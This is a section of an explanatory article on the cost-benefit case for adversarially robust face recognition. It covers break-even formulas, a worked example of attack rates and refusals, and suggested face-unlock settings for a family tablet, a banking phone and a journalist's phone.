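Organisations were no better prepared in earlier years. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews with 28 organisations, found that most lacked the tools to prevent, detect or respond to attacks on their models. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) drew on more than 250 practitioners, mostly in Europe, and cautions that the threats may change as companies use AI differently. A low number of reported attacks could mean that attacks are rare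 or that successful ones look like ordinary logins.

### The case against robust models

In 2025, Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argued that most companies should not build robust models yet. They start with a break-even rule. If an ordinary error and a successful attack cost the same, a robust model pays for its lost accuracy only when

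p × A > z

Here p is the share of inputs that are attacks, A is the ordinary model's accuracy, and z is the accuracy lost by making it robust. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. Robust training also takes more computing. Raff and colleagues put the extra computing at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount, although the nine-round method described earlier needs only about ten times the usual amount.

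They also think that p is close to zero for most companies. An attacker who knows everything about a model has usually broken into the company already, and can probably do more damage by simpler means. Attackers with less knowledge succeed less often. In an experiment that Raff and colleagues cite, attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time with imperfect knowledge and 100% of the time with full knowledge.

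Other controls can reduce the risk further without making the matcher less accurate. A face comparison service can return only "match" or "no match", so that an attacker altering a picture step by step cannot tell whether the latest change helped. It can also require a registered device or a cryptographic key before it processes a face image, though requiring a key adds a step for the customer. Requiring a registered device also helps against pictures prepared on another matcher.

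The most relevant real case that Raff and colleagues discuss is a fraud against a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to approve invoices. Criminals used stolen photos and deepfakes to impersonate other people and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues recommend fingerprints or, better, registering people in person and issuing each one a cryptographic key. A robust matcher would probably have done little to prevent the fraud, because a good deepfake looks like the victim.

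They make exceptions for governments and their suppliers, for banks and other targets that offer attackers a large reward, and for companies whose models go into other companies' products. They also found robust training useful when attackers can take a model apart on their own devices, as happened with an antivirus program. Face unlock resembles several of these cases. Phone manufacturers ship their matchers to millions of people, and a bank's face check protects money. Isolated hardware makes a phone's matcher harder to extract but does not change the reward for a successful attack.

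### The case for preparing early

The simple break-even rule treats a refused customer and an emptied account as equally bad. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs may differ by orders of magnitude. With separate costs, their model gives the break-even point as

p × cₐ × (A − z) = (1 − p) × cₙ × z

where cₐ is the cost of a successful attack and cₙ is the cost of an ordinary error. If cₐ is 10,000 times cₙ, even a very small p can justify a robust model.

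Attacks may also become more common, because altered pictures may become the easiest way in as companies improve their ordinary security. So Raff and colleagues want companies to include robustness in their long-term plans, even where they advise against it today.

If a company waits for the first attack before it starts hardening its matcher, an attacker who has found a working method can keep using it while the company trains and tests a replacement. The company can start earlier without releasing a less accurate matcher by testing its current one against new attacks, adding the cheaper controls and keeping a robust version in development.

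The strongest argument for waiting to adopt robust face matchers is that they currently lose too much accuracy. An operator might see enough attacks to justify losing one point, but the robust matchers described earlier lose far more.

### A break-even attack rate for one operator

Suppose that an operator handles a million face logins a day, nearly all of them genuine, and can buy a robust matcher that is only one percentage point less accurate. If all the additional errors are refusals, the new matcher refuses 10,000 more logins a day. At 10 cents each in typing and support, those refusals cost $1,000 a day.

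Suppose also that the ordinary matcher lets in 60% of adversarial attempts, the robust one lets in 10%, and each break-in costs $2,000. The robust matcher then prevents one break-in for every two attempts, which saves an average of $1,000 per attempt. Its extra refusals cost the operator $1,000 a day, so it breaks even at one attempt a day, or one in a million logins. It would prevent $100 of losses a day if there were one attempt every ten days, and $10,000 a day if there were ten attempts a day.

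All these numbers are invented, and the next table shows what happens when one of them changes.

| Change to the example | Attempts a day at which the choice flips |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| The robust matcher loses eight points of accuracy | 8 |
| Each refusal costs $1, because some customers give up | 10 |
| A required device key stops 90% of attempts first | 10 |
| The operator recovers most stolen money, so a break-in costs $100 | 20 |
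| A break-in costs no more than a refusal | 20,000 |

The simple rule assumes conditions close to those in the last row, which is why it makes robust models look so unattractive. The device key row supports a different point from Raff and colleagues, that an operator should add cheap controls first and then consider whether the remaining attacks justify a robust matcher.

The attack rate is the hardest number to find. Raff and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of decisions by hand to put an upper limit on it. But finding no attacks among 10,000 logins would show only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, or 300 a day in a system with a million daily logins. To rule out more than one attack a day, the operator would have to check about 3 million logins. Tracing fraud reports back to the logins that preceded them is more practical, although some victims never report fraud.

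### Three devices, configured

The best settings differ for a tablet that a family shares, a phone with a banking app, and the phone of a journalist who protects confidential sources. Owners cannot change the threshold or the models, so they can control those only by choosing which device to buy.

| Setting | Family tablet | Banking phone | Journalist's phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face unlock | On | On | Off |
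| Match threshold | Fairly loose | Stricter | No effect while face unlock is off |
| Camera and liveness check | An ordinary camera will do | Depth camera or Android Class 3 | Same as the banking phone, in case the owner turns face unlock on |
| Robust matcher | Not worth extra refusals | Worth having if it costs few refusals | No effect while face unlock is off |
| Template | Enrol children again as they grow | Reset if a relative has known the passcode | Delete it |
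| Software and model updates | Automatic | As soon as they arrive | As soon as they arrive |
| Second appearance | Another adult | None | None |
| Attention check | On, unless it causes trouble | On | On whenever face unlock is on |
| Unlocking with a mask | On if useful | Off | Off |
| Passcode | Six digits, known to the adults | Long, known only to the owner | A long password |
| What a face may open | The lock screen | The lock screen and low-risk apps | Nothing |
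| What to keep off the device | Parents' email, bank and work accounts | Recovery codes and scans of identity documents | Sources' names and unpublished material |

Face unlock can be permissive on a shared family tablet that holds little private data. If the tablet learns the face of a child who knows the passcode, the family has less typing to do, though the same behavior would be a security problem on a private phone. Purchases should need a separate password that the children do not know.

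On a phone used for banking, the owner can use face unlock for the many low-risk unlocks each day and a fingerprint or separate PIN for money, much as the security experts preferred. Biometric Update reports that banking apps and digital wallets no longer accept Android face unlock based on flat images, though recent Pixels are an exception. The owner should also lock the email app and turn on Stolen Device Protection or Identity Check.

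The bank can accept only Class 3 biometrics on Android, require its own PIN for new payees, and set a low limit on transfers approved by face alone. These measures also reduce the harm from photos, masks and stolen passcodes, which a robust matcher would not stop.

The journalist gives up the most convenience. Typing a long password 100 times a day at four seconds each takes nearly seven minutes. In return, nobody can open the phone with a photo, a mask or the journalist's own face. Onlookers could see the password being typed, though, so a journalist who works mainly in cafés and on trains may be safer with face unlock on for part of the day. They should then turn it off before meeting a source or entering any situation in which somebody might force them to unlock the phone. Either way, sources' names should stay off the phone.
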